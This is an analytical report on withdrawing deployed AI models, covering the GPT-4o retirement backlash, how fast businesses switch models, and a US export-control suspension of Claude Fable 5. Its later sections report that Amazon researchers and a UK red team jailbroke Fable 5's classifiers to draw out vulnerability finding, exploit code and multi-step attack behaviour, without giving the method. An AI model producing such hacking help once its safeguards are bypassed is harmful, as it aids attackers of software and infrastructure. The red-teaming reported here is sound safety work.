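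Users protested at once. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, describes people who had treated the older models as therapists, friends or romantic partners. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions, quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, the automatic switch broke routines that others had built around particular models, and some cancelled their subscriptions.

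The day after the launch, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, who regained it over the weekend. On 12 August OpenAI restored it to the menu for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Three days later the company made GPT-5's manner warmer. The release notes do not list a return of GPT-4o for free users, who made up the great majority of users.

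*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that carried the protest's hashtag, #keep4o, between 6 and 14 August. About 13% described dependence on GPT-4o for work or other tasks, and about 27% described an emotional attachment. One person who ran a creative business called the unannounced loss a huge blow. Arguments about users' rights appeared in 28% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 15% of those that didn't.

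These posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are hardly typical of the 700 million who used ChatGPT each week. The posts show that replacing a model with a stronger one can still be a serious loss for some people, but not how many. That loss is also hard to predict from tests of ability, because many protesters valued GPT-4o's manner, or the habits they had built around it, more than its skill.

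OpenAI had not presented the removal as a safety measure. But although it had just acknowledged GPT-4o's failures with vulnerable users, within days it offered the model again to paying users. A developer that halted a model because of emotional dependency could expect the same pressure, with the most attached users among the loudest. It would also have to consider that a sudden halt might harm them. Willison relays a related concern from Casey Fiesler, a professor who studies technology ethics, that losing a model without warning could badly affect someone who relies on it for life advice.

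OpenAI later used a narrower measure. In September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model partway through, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. This brought new complaints from people who wanted to keep the model they had selected. A central service can limit a model this way in the conversations that seem most dangerous and leave it available for the rest.

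### The final retirement in 2026

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) justified the decision by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time, so the figure implies about 900,000 people if OpenAI meant 0.1% of weekly users, or about 300,000 if it meant daily users. Most users had no access to GPT-4o, which was limited to paid plans. If 4% to 8% of users paid, as estimates from other dates suggest, then roughly 1% to 2.5% of those with access chose GPT-4o on a given day.

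Users protested again despite two weeks' notice. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts under the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that the February peak was higher than the one in August. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten each, so the higher peak may partly reflect a committed group that had six months to organise.

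Wu used an AI model to sort the posts by content. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% argued that nothing else was an adequate replacement. Only about 2% of all the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about finding an alternative. Substitution may therefore work poorly for people attached to one model, even when a rival performs as well on tests. It seems to have worked well enough for most users, since OpenAI reported that the vast majority of use had already moved to GPT-5.2.

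The retirement was less abrupt for businesses. OpenAI let them keep GPT-4o until 3 April in the customised chatbots they had built inside ChatGPT, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. In the API, OpenAI removed the version it updated to match ChatGPT's on 17 February, according to Wu, but kept an older one from November 2024. Other companies' software could therefore keep using GPT-4o after it had left the app.

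Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* predicted that the episode would push OpenAI towards slower and more considered changes, and its handling of old models has since fitted that prediction. OpenAI kept GPT-5 available to paying users for three months after GPT-5.1 arrived in November 2025. In May 2026 it gave 30 days' notice before retiring GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice before retiring o3. A halt prompted by a serious danger could not wait that long, but OpenAI could still move people to an earlier model, as it did in April 2025, if that model did not have the same flaw.

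## How quickly businesses move their software onto a new model

OpenAI could move ChatGPT's users onto GPT-5 by changing a default on its own servers. A business that uses a model through an API usually has to switch models itself, because its software specifies a model in each request. Companies that already use AI often switch within weeks of a release, and some do so the same day, but companies that don't use AI yet take much longer to start.

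### What the move involves

Changing the model's name in the software is the quick part of a switch. *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), from the web-hosting company Vercel, describes it as a one-line change for customers of Vercel's gateway, which routes requests to models. Other companies run their own routing software, such as LiteLLM.

LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support* explains how to use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from the day of its release, 9 June 2026. An administrator presses a button to reload LiteLLM's price list, which makes the new model available through Anthropic and three cloud companies, even in older versions of the program. The administrator then adds the model's name and an access key to a settings file and sends a test question. Companies that store the price list in their own copy of LiteLLM have to install a newer version first, but the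 whole process still takes minutes.

Access through a cloud company takes a few more steps. On Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, customers had to agree to share their prompts with Anthropic, which could keep them for up to 30 days. Microsoft's Azure gave some customers an initial quota of zero, so they might have to apply for capacity before sending anything. Changing the settings is quick, but a programmer at a bank needs approval from lawyers and security staff before letting another company store customers' details for a month. In a large organisation, that approval could easily take weeks or months.

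Concerns of this kind seem to have slowed adoption of Fable 5. The Financial Times story *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that Ara Kharazian, chief economist of the payments company Ramp, saw data retention rules imposed by the Trump administration as one obstacle.

Businesses also need time to adapt and test their software. Fable 5 doesn't accept some settings that programmers use with other models, such as temperature, which controls how much the answers vary, or a fixed limit on reasoning. Programmers have to rewrite software that relies on these settings. Even when the software runs, the new model may answer the same question differently from the old one. An airline that changes the model behind its customer-service bot would want to replay old conversations and check that the bot still applies the refund rules correctly. Testing might take an afternoon for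 an internal tool and several weeks for a service that handles thousands of passengers.

A company that changes supplier needs a new contract, which usually involves a security review and a negotiation over price and liability. Hardly anyone publishes figures for how long this takes, but it can take months in a large organisation. Upgrading to the current supplier's next model avoids most of this work. That may be one reason why, in a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures (2025), 66% of those building on AI models had upgraded within the same supplier over the past year, while 11% had changed supplier and 23% had not switched models.

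### The share of use that new models gain in their first weeks

In June and July 2025, Menlo Ventures surveyed 150 technical decision-makers who were building AI applications at companies with at least 5,000 employees or at startups that had raised at least $5 million. Within a month of Claude 4's release in May, 45% of the Anthropic users among them had adopted Claude Sonnet 4, and the share on Sonnet 3.5 had fallen from 83% to 16%. Part of that fall probably came earlier, after Sonnet 3.7 was released in February. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, so it had an interest in showing that customers wanted the newest Claude. The percentages are also imprecise because they cover only the Anthropic users among the 150 respondents.

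*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses data from OpenRouter, a gateway that can count requests directly, on the ten open-weight models that processed the most tokens each month. Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, had no share of these tokens before it released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, but had 27.2% by January 2026. Its share of all OpenRouter traffic was smaller, because the figures leave out closed models. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later, although a company whose models drop out of the top ten counts as zero even if some people still use them.

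Vercel publishes similar figures for its own gateway, whose customers are mostly teams with applications or agents that call models automatically. *AI Gateway production index* (2026) covers more than 200,000 teams up to April 2026, and one of its monthly updates, *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), covers June.

| Model | Time since release | Share gained | Data |
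|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Within a month | 45% of Anthropic users surveyed | Menlo Ventures |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | By the following month | 27.2% of tokens among the ten leading open-weight models (all Xiaomi models) | Lambert and Brand |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | First full month | Most tokens in the Sonnet series | Vercel |
| GLM-5.2, from Z.AI | About two weeks | 76% of the GLM series' tokens in June 2026 | Vercel |
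| Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot | Two weeks | Nearly two-thirds of tokens in the Kimi series | Vercel |

Vercel's customers moved to Sonnet 4.6 by choice, since the older Sonnet models stayed available on the gateway. The last three rows compare a model only with its developer's older ones, so a model can have a high share even if few people use that developer's models. Kimi K3's share is also a poor measure of switching, because use of the older Kimi models fell only slightly. Nearly all of K3's traffic was new to Moonshot, though some of it may have come from other developers' models.

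Figures for the whole gateway avoid this problem. In July 2026, 81% of its tokens went to models that were not on it six months earlier. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in five changed at least a quarter of their model mix. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports later data from Vercel, in which models have a half-life of six weeks and most traffic goes to models less than two months old.

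Vercel's customers probably switch faster than most businesses, because a gateway is especially useful to a company that expects to change models often. Vercel also has a commercial reason to present frequent switching as normal.

Large corporations may be almost as quick, at least at adding new models. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) of a16z, an investment firm with a stake in OpenAI, report a survey of 100 senior executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest. By January 2026, 46% of the OpenAI customers surveyed were using GPT-5.2, released in December, in production, meaning for real work and not only in tests. Many also kept older OpenAI models because they still worked well enough. A company counts as a user of GPT-5.2 even if only one of its departments has moved to it, so the figure doesn't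 measure how much of the companies' work had moved.

### Fable 5 and Opus 5 in the summer of 2026

Fable 5 spread more slowly among businesses than its abilities might suggest. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* calls it the best model on the market, but it cost twice as much as Anthropic's previous flagship, Opus 4.8. The US government also had it suspended from 12 June to the end of the month. In its first month back, it made up only 6% of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending there. By comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship, made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens.

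Ramp's figures cover American businesses that use its payment services. The breakdown by model comes only from customers of a Ramp tool for tracking token costs, which are somewhat more likely than other businesses to be technology companies. Ramp therefore expects Fable 5's share was even lower among businesses in general.

Vercel's customers adopted Fable 5 more readily than Ramp's. In July, Fable 5 accounted for 13.2% of all spending on Vercel's gateway, at list prices, and Anthropic's models together made up 65.1%. Fable 5's share of Anthropic spending was therefore about 20%, nearly twice its share in Ramp's data. The two samples differ this much even though both lean towards technical businesses and cover roughly the same month, so an estimate of how far a model has spread among businesses in general could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

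Opus 5, a smaller and cheaper model that Anthropic released on 24 July, spread faster. Willison (2026) reproduces a Ramp breakdown in which Opus 5 received 3.5% of July's spending on Anthropic's models and Fable 5 received 8.0%. The ten models listed account for only 63% of that spending. If Ramp couldn't assign the rest to a model, Fable 5 received nearly 13% of the assigned spending, which is close to the 11.4% in Ramp's own article.

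Opus 5's 3.5% share of the month's spending all came in the last eight days. If customers spent about the same amount every day, Opus 5 took roughly 14% of their spending on those days, which would already put it ahead of Fable 5. The Financial Times confirms that Opus 5 soon overtook Fable 5 in business spending. A dangerous flaw in Opus 5, the cheaper model, would therefore have affected more business software within days of its launch than the same flaw in the more capable Fable 5.

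Companies can also restrict their own staff's use of a new model. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that some had introduced company-wide defaults to limit the use of the most capable models, mainly to save money. The share of tokens going to those models fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45%. A company with such a default could probably use it to move most of its staff off a dangerous model in one step, before the developer or a government decides what to do.

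### Trying a model and depending on it

A model can attract many business customers before any of them depend on it. When the developer TypeSafe AI released Jev in September 2026, the share of Vercel's teams that used it in the first 24 hours was more than twice that of any other recent model, according to Vercel's *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history*. Most of those teams could presumably have dropped it easily the next day. In GLM-5.2's first two weeks, its number of customers grew much faster than its token use, which suggests that many of them were only trying it.

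In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 44% of the large companies used Anthropic's models in production, and just over 63% were either using them in production or testing them. About three in ten of Anthropic's customers in the survey were therefore only testing its models, and could have lost them without any interruption to their operations.

Many companies also use more than one supplier. In the same survey, 81% were using or testing models from at least three families, up from 68% less than a year before. Smaller businesses use fewer. *Anthropic's breakout month* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 16% of Ramp's business customers paid for both OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2026, twice the share a year earlier. Kharazian suggests that companies might keep both because different teams prefer different models, or might be trying Anthropic as a second supplier before settling on one.

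Later data favour the first explanation. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that in October 2026, 44.8% of Ramp's businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid for AI of any kind. The first two figures add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of the businesses, or about half of those that paid for AI, must have paid both companies. If companies had been settling on one supplier, this overlap would have shrunk.

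Having a second supplier makes losing the first less disruptive, though by less than these figures might suggest. The business already has a contract and a security review in place, so it can skip the slowest steps of switching. Gateways can also replace a model automatically. On Vercel's gateway, about 3.5% of requests succeed only after the first choice fails and the gateway sends them elsewhere. But most of these failures are brief, and a request counts as successful if it gets any answer, even one worse than the first model would have given.

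The number of models a company uses also overstates how many substitutes it has. Vercel's largest customers, with more than 10 million requests a month, regularly used 35 models on average, while those with 1,000 to 10,000 requests used three. Vercel counts 100 requests in a month as regular use, which is one in 100,000 for a team with 10 million requests. Many of the 35 also do different jobs, such as sorting incoming questions, reading screenshots or handling difficult reasoning. If the reasoning model becomes unavailable, a model that reads screenshots cheaply may not be able to replace it.

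Companies in the a16z survey divided their work similarly, often using OpenAI for general chatbots and Anthropic for programming. On Vercel's gateway, Anthropic received more than 80% of spending on coding agents in July 2026. A halt covering every Anthropic model would have forced many of those customers to move their most expensive work to models they had chosen not to use for it. This may be why Wang and colleagues find that switching costs are rising even as companies use more model families.

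A halt on a single new model is much less disruptive, especially in the first weeks after its release. Most companies upgrade within one supplier's range, and the previous model usually remains available under the same contract, so they can switch back by changing the model name in their software. Switching back becomes harder as they adjust their software to the new model and build features that the old one can't handle, and as the developer retires the old one. A new model can therefore take over most of its series' traffic in a month while companies still depend on it little, and a halt at that point can prevent a great deal of harm with modest disruption.

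### Whether organisations slow the spread of AI

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace at which AI transforms society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in AI's abilities, which they expect to remain fast. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They think reform could shorten such delays. An earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, made the stronger claim that adoption lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes can kill people.

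A six-week half-life for models is consistent with this view, because a company that replaces Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 in its programming tools keeps the same staff, contracts and ways of working. It did the slow work when it first adopted AI.

Ramp's data on who uses AI fit the argument better. In October 2026, 43% of its businesses paid nothing for AI. Kharazian calculates that 1% of businesses supplied 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue from this group, and that most of these were technology, finance and technical services companies. The median business in the top 1% spent $10,200 per employee per month, over 600 times the $16.32 spent by the median business overall. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Ramp's figures don't include free accounts or subscriptions that employees pay for themselves, so some businesses that appear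 to use no AI do use it informally.

Businesses also seem to hand little work over to AI entirely. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) shows that businesses' token use stays steady through the working week and falls sharply at weekends, much like their other card spending. Stevens concludes that people still direct most of this AI use. The evidence is indirect, because an engineer who starts an agent on Monday morning and leaves it to work alone until evening would produce the same pattern.

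Customer support rose from 0.8% of the classified spending in June 2026 to 13.3% in October. A few very large customers could have caused much of that rise, because a small number of companies account for most of the spending. Ramp had also only just begun to publish figures by department. If the rise is real, at least some companies started using AI for a new kind of work within four months, so new uses don't always spread slowly.

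A halt has more time to take effect in sectors that adopt new models slowly. In the first weeks after a release, software and finance companies are likely to account for most business use of a new model, and they can usually return to an older one quickly. Hospitals and power companies are less likely to have adopted it yet. This delay offers little protection against criminals, who don't need a contract or a security review before they use a model to attack a hospital.

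The protection also weakens as more organisations adopt AI. In the a16z survey, 65% of large companies preferred to get AI from their existing software suppliers when they could, and those suppliers may choose which model to use. A hospital might spend three years approving its first AI system and then receive a new model in a routine update from the supplier. A flaw in that model could reach patients within weeks of its release, when the hospital can no longer easily work without the system.

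## Claude Fable 5: suspended by government order three days after launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and by Friday night its customers had lost access. Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards, and the US Commerce Department had responded with export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The suspension lasted about 18 days and began before businesses had had much time to build on the model.

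The controls also covered Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 went only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, who use it to defend software against attack. Fable 5, the version for general use, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block anything that looks like help with hacking. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past such protections.

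### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic before Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, discussed the matter with US officials, according to *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times story republished by The Irish Times. Nolan dates Jassy's discussion to Thursday, while the Financial Times dates it to Friday. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the danger.

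The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and provided no details of the threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable 5. According to Nolan, Amodei had argued on the calls that the jailbreak was narrow.

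Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the arrival of the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after the 90 minutes had run out. The companies' status notices help date the shutdown that followed. IsDown has copies of Anthropic's notice (*We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, 2026) and AWS's (*Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*, 2026).

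| Date and time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials demand that Anthropic take both models down, according to its source |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| 12 June, 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic posts notice of the suspension |
| 12 June, 9:26 p.m. | AWS posts notice that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access |
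| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

Amazon's finding reached officials within two or three days of the launch. They made their decision within a day, and Anthropic carried it out less than five hours after receiving the letter. OpenAI had taken about a day to roll back GPT-4o, which required moving traffic to an earlier version, whereas Anthropic only had to refuse requests for two models and leave customers to choose another. Restoring access took far longer, because Anthropic had to review Amazon's evidence with the government, train a better classifier and convince officials that it worked.

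### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order was an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", according to a Bloomberg story in News Times (2026). US export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The order therefore covered a French programmer in Paris, an Indian engineer in California and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not an American citizen in Chicago.

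Anthropic says it suspended access for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An IP address shows a customer's approximate location but not their nationality. Checking nationality is even harder for business customers, because an API request identifies the company's account and not the employee using it. Anthropic could have asked these customers to collect proof of citizenship from their staff, but that would have taken longer than one evening.

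Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT was much easier to confine to its target because OpenAI could apply it by location. The American order affected users in every country because the government had authority over the developer, and it affected Americans because Anthropic couldn't separate them from other users.

The order might not have survived a legal challenge. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, a deemed export requires the "release" of technology, and letting a foreigner use Fable 5 probably doesn't qualify. The Commerce Department has traditionally applied the term to handing over something like source code, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The objection is weaker for foreign Anthropic employees who work directly with the model's weights. A developer might therefore have grounds to resist a similar order, and the June shutdown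 was fast partly because Anthropic chose to comply while it objected.

The government had few other tools. President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, but it provided no mechanism for stopping a release, according to the Financial Times. Export controls also let the department act without consulting other agencies. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, told a congressional committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the rules did not require one.

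The government first eased the restrictions through a letter from Lutnick on 26 June, which removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 at organisations named in an annex (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The exemption covered deemed exports, so Anthropic could serve those organisations without checking each employee's nationality. Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, despite having fewer safeguards, because its users were few enough for officials to approve by name. O'Brien and colleagues had proposed approved lists of this kind as a measure short of full shutdown.

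### How the halt passed through resellers and gateways

By launch day Anthropic had made Fable 5 available in many places besides its own app, and the halt had to work in all of them. Outlook Respawn lists 13 channels, including three large cloud services, the programming tools GitHub Copilot and Cursor, and Vercel's gateway.

The cloud companies had to revoke access themselves, so Anthropic asked AWS to do so for both models, for all users in all regions. AWS announced the revocation 36 minutes after Anthropic posted its own notice, and told customers that Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous flagship, still worked. The request went smoothly, but it was backed by a government order and the two companies had close commercial ties. A small hosting company in another country might have been harder to persuade.

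Gateways and programming tools had less to do, since their requests fail once the company running the model rejects them. Vercel told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know whether the model would return. The web-hosting company Netlify posted a notice that requests for Fable 5 were failing at 4:25 a.m. Eastern time, more than seven hours after Anthropic's notice. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), which preserves Netlify's notice, shows that Netlify marked the incident as resolved two days later, while the model was still offline. Status pages are therefore an imprecise record of when a halt starts, and especially of when it ends.

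Some gateways could have weakened a partial halt. OpenRouter lists five providers for Fable 5: Anthropic, two AWS services, Microsoft's Azure and Google's Vertex AI. If one returns an error, OpenRouter automatically tries another. If Anthropic had suspended the model only on its own servers, OpenRouter could have sent many requests to Amazon or Google without the customer noticing.

Most customers also had an alternative. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reports that running sessions began to fail while new requests quietly fell back, presumably to an older model. An engineer who had left Fable 5 rewriting a large program on Friday afternoon might have lost that evening's work, but someone who opened a new session on Saturday might not have noticed the change at first.

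When the controls ended, Anthropic restored its own services first and promised to restore access on the three clouds as quickly as possible. Vercel's customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, with the same model behind updated classifiers, according to *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* (Zheng, 2026).

### How far Fable 5 had spread by the third day

The clearest measure of Fable 5's spread comes from Vercel. Within four days of the model's launch, Vercel's customers were sending it about 22 requests for every 100 they sent to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 cost twice as much, so if requests to the two models were similar in length, customers were spending about 44 cents on it for every dollar they spent on Opus 4.8.

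OpenRouter's traffic also suggests a quick start. *Quantitative Analysis*, a study of the suspension based on OpenRouter's data, found that users' prompts to Anthropic's models rose from about 4.6 trillion tokens in the week before the launch to about 6 trillion in launch week. That was a 30% increase, while traffic across OpenRouter grew by about 21%. Fable 5 was available for only about half of launch week. The totals cover all of Anthropic's models, so they can't show how much of the increase came from Fable 5 or how much Opus traffic it replaced. OpenRouter's figures also leave out requests that customers keep private, according to its *AI Model Rankings* (2026).

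Anthropic gave a much larger figure on 12 June, when its statement objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Fable 5 can't have had that many users, and probably far fewer people than that had access to it. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* lists only paid plans (Pro, Max, Team and enterprise) at launch. Anthropic still tells users of its free plan that Fable models aren't available to them. Even ChatGPT had only a little over 100 million paying users in December 2026, and Claude would have needed about twice that many in June for Anthropic's phrase to be accurate.

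Other people could reach Fable 5 through Copilot, Cursor or an employer's software, but many of these channels serve programmers, a much smaller group than the general public. The phrase may refer to everyone who uses Anthropic's products, or to everyone who could have bought a subscription. Neither group's size is a good basis for estimating how many people a flaw in Fable 5 could have affected in three days.

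Early use also overstated how committed subscribers were to Fable 5. Anthropic included the model in its paid plans at no extra charge until 22 June, after which subscribers were to pay for it with usage credits. This gave them a good reason to try an expensive model in its first week, whether or not they meant to keep using it.

### The cost of the suspension

The immediate loss seems to have been small for most businesses. *Quantitative Analysis* cites the research firm Forrester, which judged that the direct loss was limited because Fable 5 had been available for only 72 hours and companies had not yet integrated it deeply. Companies that had adopted it could also return to Anthropic's other models, which all kept running.

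Some users may have lost more. According to Nolan, the British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5, but his remark doesn't show how many there were or whether they were doing more than trying it.

The loss of Mythos 5 may have mattered more, though it had far fewer users. Allied governments were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. They can't have come to depend on Mythos 5 in three days, but selected organisations had used its predecessor, Mythos Preview, for longer. A security team that had moved its work to Mythos 5 lost the best available tool, while attackers could still use weaker ones. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Financial Times that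 export controls were very poorly suited to the purpose, because allies were supposed to be using the model for cyber defence at that time.

The order also damaged confidence in American suppliers. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Nolan reports that the shutdown renewed calls in Europe for "sovereign AI", meaning models and computers under a country's own control. A French ministry that switched to an open-weight model would be safe from another such order, but no government could then withdraw the model if it proved dangerous.

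The order may also lead companies to report fewer flaws. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could discourage AI developers from being open with the government. Amazon's researchers had told Anthropic what they found, and within days the government had stopped the product. Another developer might decide to fix such a problem quietly, which would slow detection for everyone else.

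After the halt, Fable 5 remained somewhat less convenient to use. Anthropic acknowledges that its new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and passes them to Opus 4.8. Users also complained about a weekly limit and the coming switch to usage credits, which *Quantitative Analysis* treats as conditions of the return. But Anthropic had announced the credits at launch, before the government's order, so complaints about them are weak evidence of harm from the halt.

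### Where the traffic went

Many commentators thought the suspension benefited GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.AI released the same week. *Quantitative Analysis* reached that conclusion from the weekly shares of prompt tokens on OpenRouter.

| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
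| Z.AI (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% |

Anthropic lost 3.1 percentage points after launch week while GLM gained 6.7, but the figures don't support the simple explanation that Fable's users moved to GLM.

The weekly table seems to count only GLM-5.2, but daily figures in the same study show an older model, GLM-5.1, handling about 63 billion prompt tokens a day in early June, nearly 2% of the gateway's traffic. With both versions included, GLM's share rose from about 1.8% before Fable's launch to about 7.2% at the end of the month, a gain of about five and a half points.

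Anthropic's fall also looks larger than it was because it is measured from the week when Fable 5's launch had just raised the company's share by 1.6 points. Compared with the week before the launch, Anthropic's share at the end of June was down by only 1.5 points, and it was handling about 23% more prompt tokens because the whole gateway had grown. DeepSeek lost nearly seven points over the same period, though no government had suspended its models, so GLM may have taken more traffic from DeepSeek than from Anthropic.

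The timing points to GLM-5.2's release as the main cause of GLM's growth. *Quantitative Analysis* dates that release to one day after the ban, but this fits only the release to subscribers. The shutdown came on 12 June. Z.AI gave GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding plan on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). On OpenRouter, GLM's traffic was below its earlier average on each of the three days after the shutdown, including Monday 15 June, a working day. It then rose from 50 billion tokens on Monday to 262 billion on Tuesday, when Z.AI announced the new model, and 600 billion on Wednesday.

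Programmers who had lost Fable 5 may still have been more willing than usual to try a new rival. They were unlikely to move to the ageing GLM-5.1 over the weekend, so the lack of an immediate jump doesn't rule out an effect of the ban. But GLM-5.2 was attractive regardless of the ban because it cost about a fifth as much as Opus 4.8. Open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway had also been rising, from 11% in April to 29% in June, mostly because of DeepSeek. Estimating how much the suspension contributed would require data on what Fable's own users did after 12 June, which totals by model don't provide.

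Most Claude Fable 5 users probably stayed with Anthropic after the suspension. Anthropic's volume on OpenRouter fell by only about 5% between launch week and the end of June. Its share of spending on Vercel's gateway went from 65% in May to 61% in June, then back to 65.1% in July. The June dip was within ordinary variation, since April's share had also been about 61%.

For a halt meant to protect the public, this kind of substitution is mostly good news. Users who moved to Opus 4.8 could continue most of their work on a model that was weaker at hacking. A move to GLM-5.2 is harder to judge. *Quantitative Analysis* cites a test by the security company Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 detected software vulnerabilities better than Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A capable tool for finding vulnerabilities therefore became available to download four days after Fable 5 went offline. This doesn't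 make GLM-5.2 as dangerous as Mythos 5, which can also exploit the flaws it finds. At 1.51 terabytes, GLM-5.2 is too large for ordinary computers, but it can run on rented servers.

### Whether the halt prevented any harm

The government was worried about the capabilities behind Fable's safeguards. According to Freifeld of Reuters, Lutnick warned in his letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain or use the models. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, only the safeguards kept paying subscribers from using hacking abilities that Anthropic itself describes as better than those of all but the most skilled human experts. According to Nolan, an administration official told Axios that rival models did not pose the same risk because they had not reached Mythos's level.

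There was some independent evidence that skilled people could get past the safeguards. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Xander Davies, who leads a team at Britain's AI Security Institute that tries to break models' protections, as saying on launch day that the team had found a jailbreak within a few hours that drew harmful answers to single questions. In two more days, the team extended it so that the model sometimes carried out several steps of an attack. Davies called this substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. A well-resourced foreign intelligence service might have made similar progress.

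There is much less evidence that anyone had misused the model. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak that Amazon found. Its unnamed sources did not explain what the suspicion was based on. Anthropic said that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their discussions, and that the company prohibits use of its products from within China.

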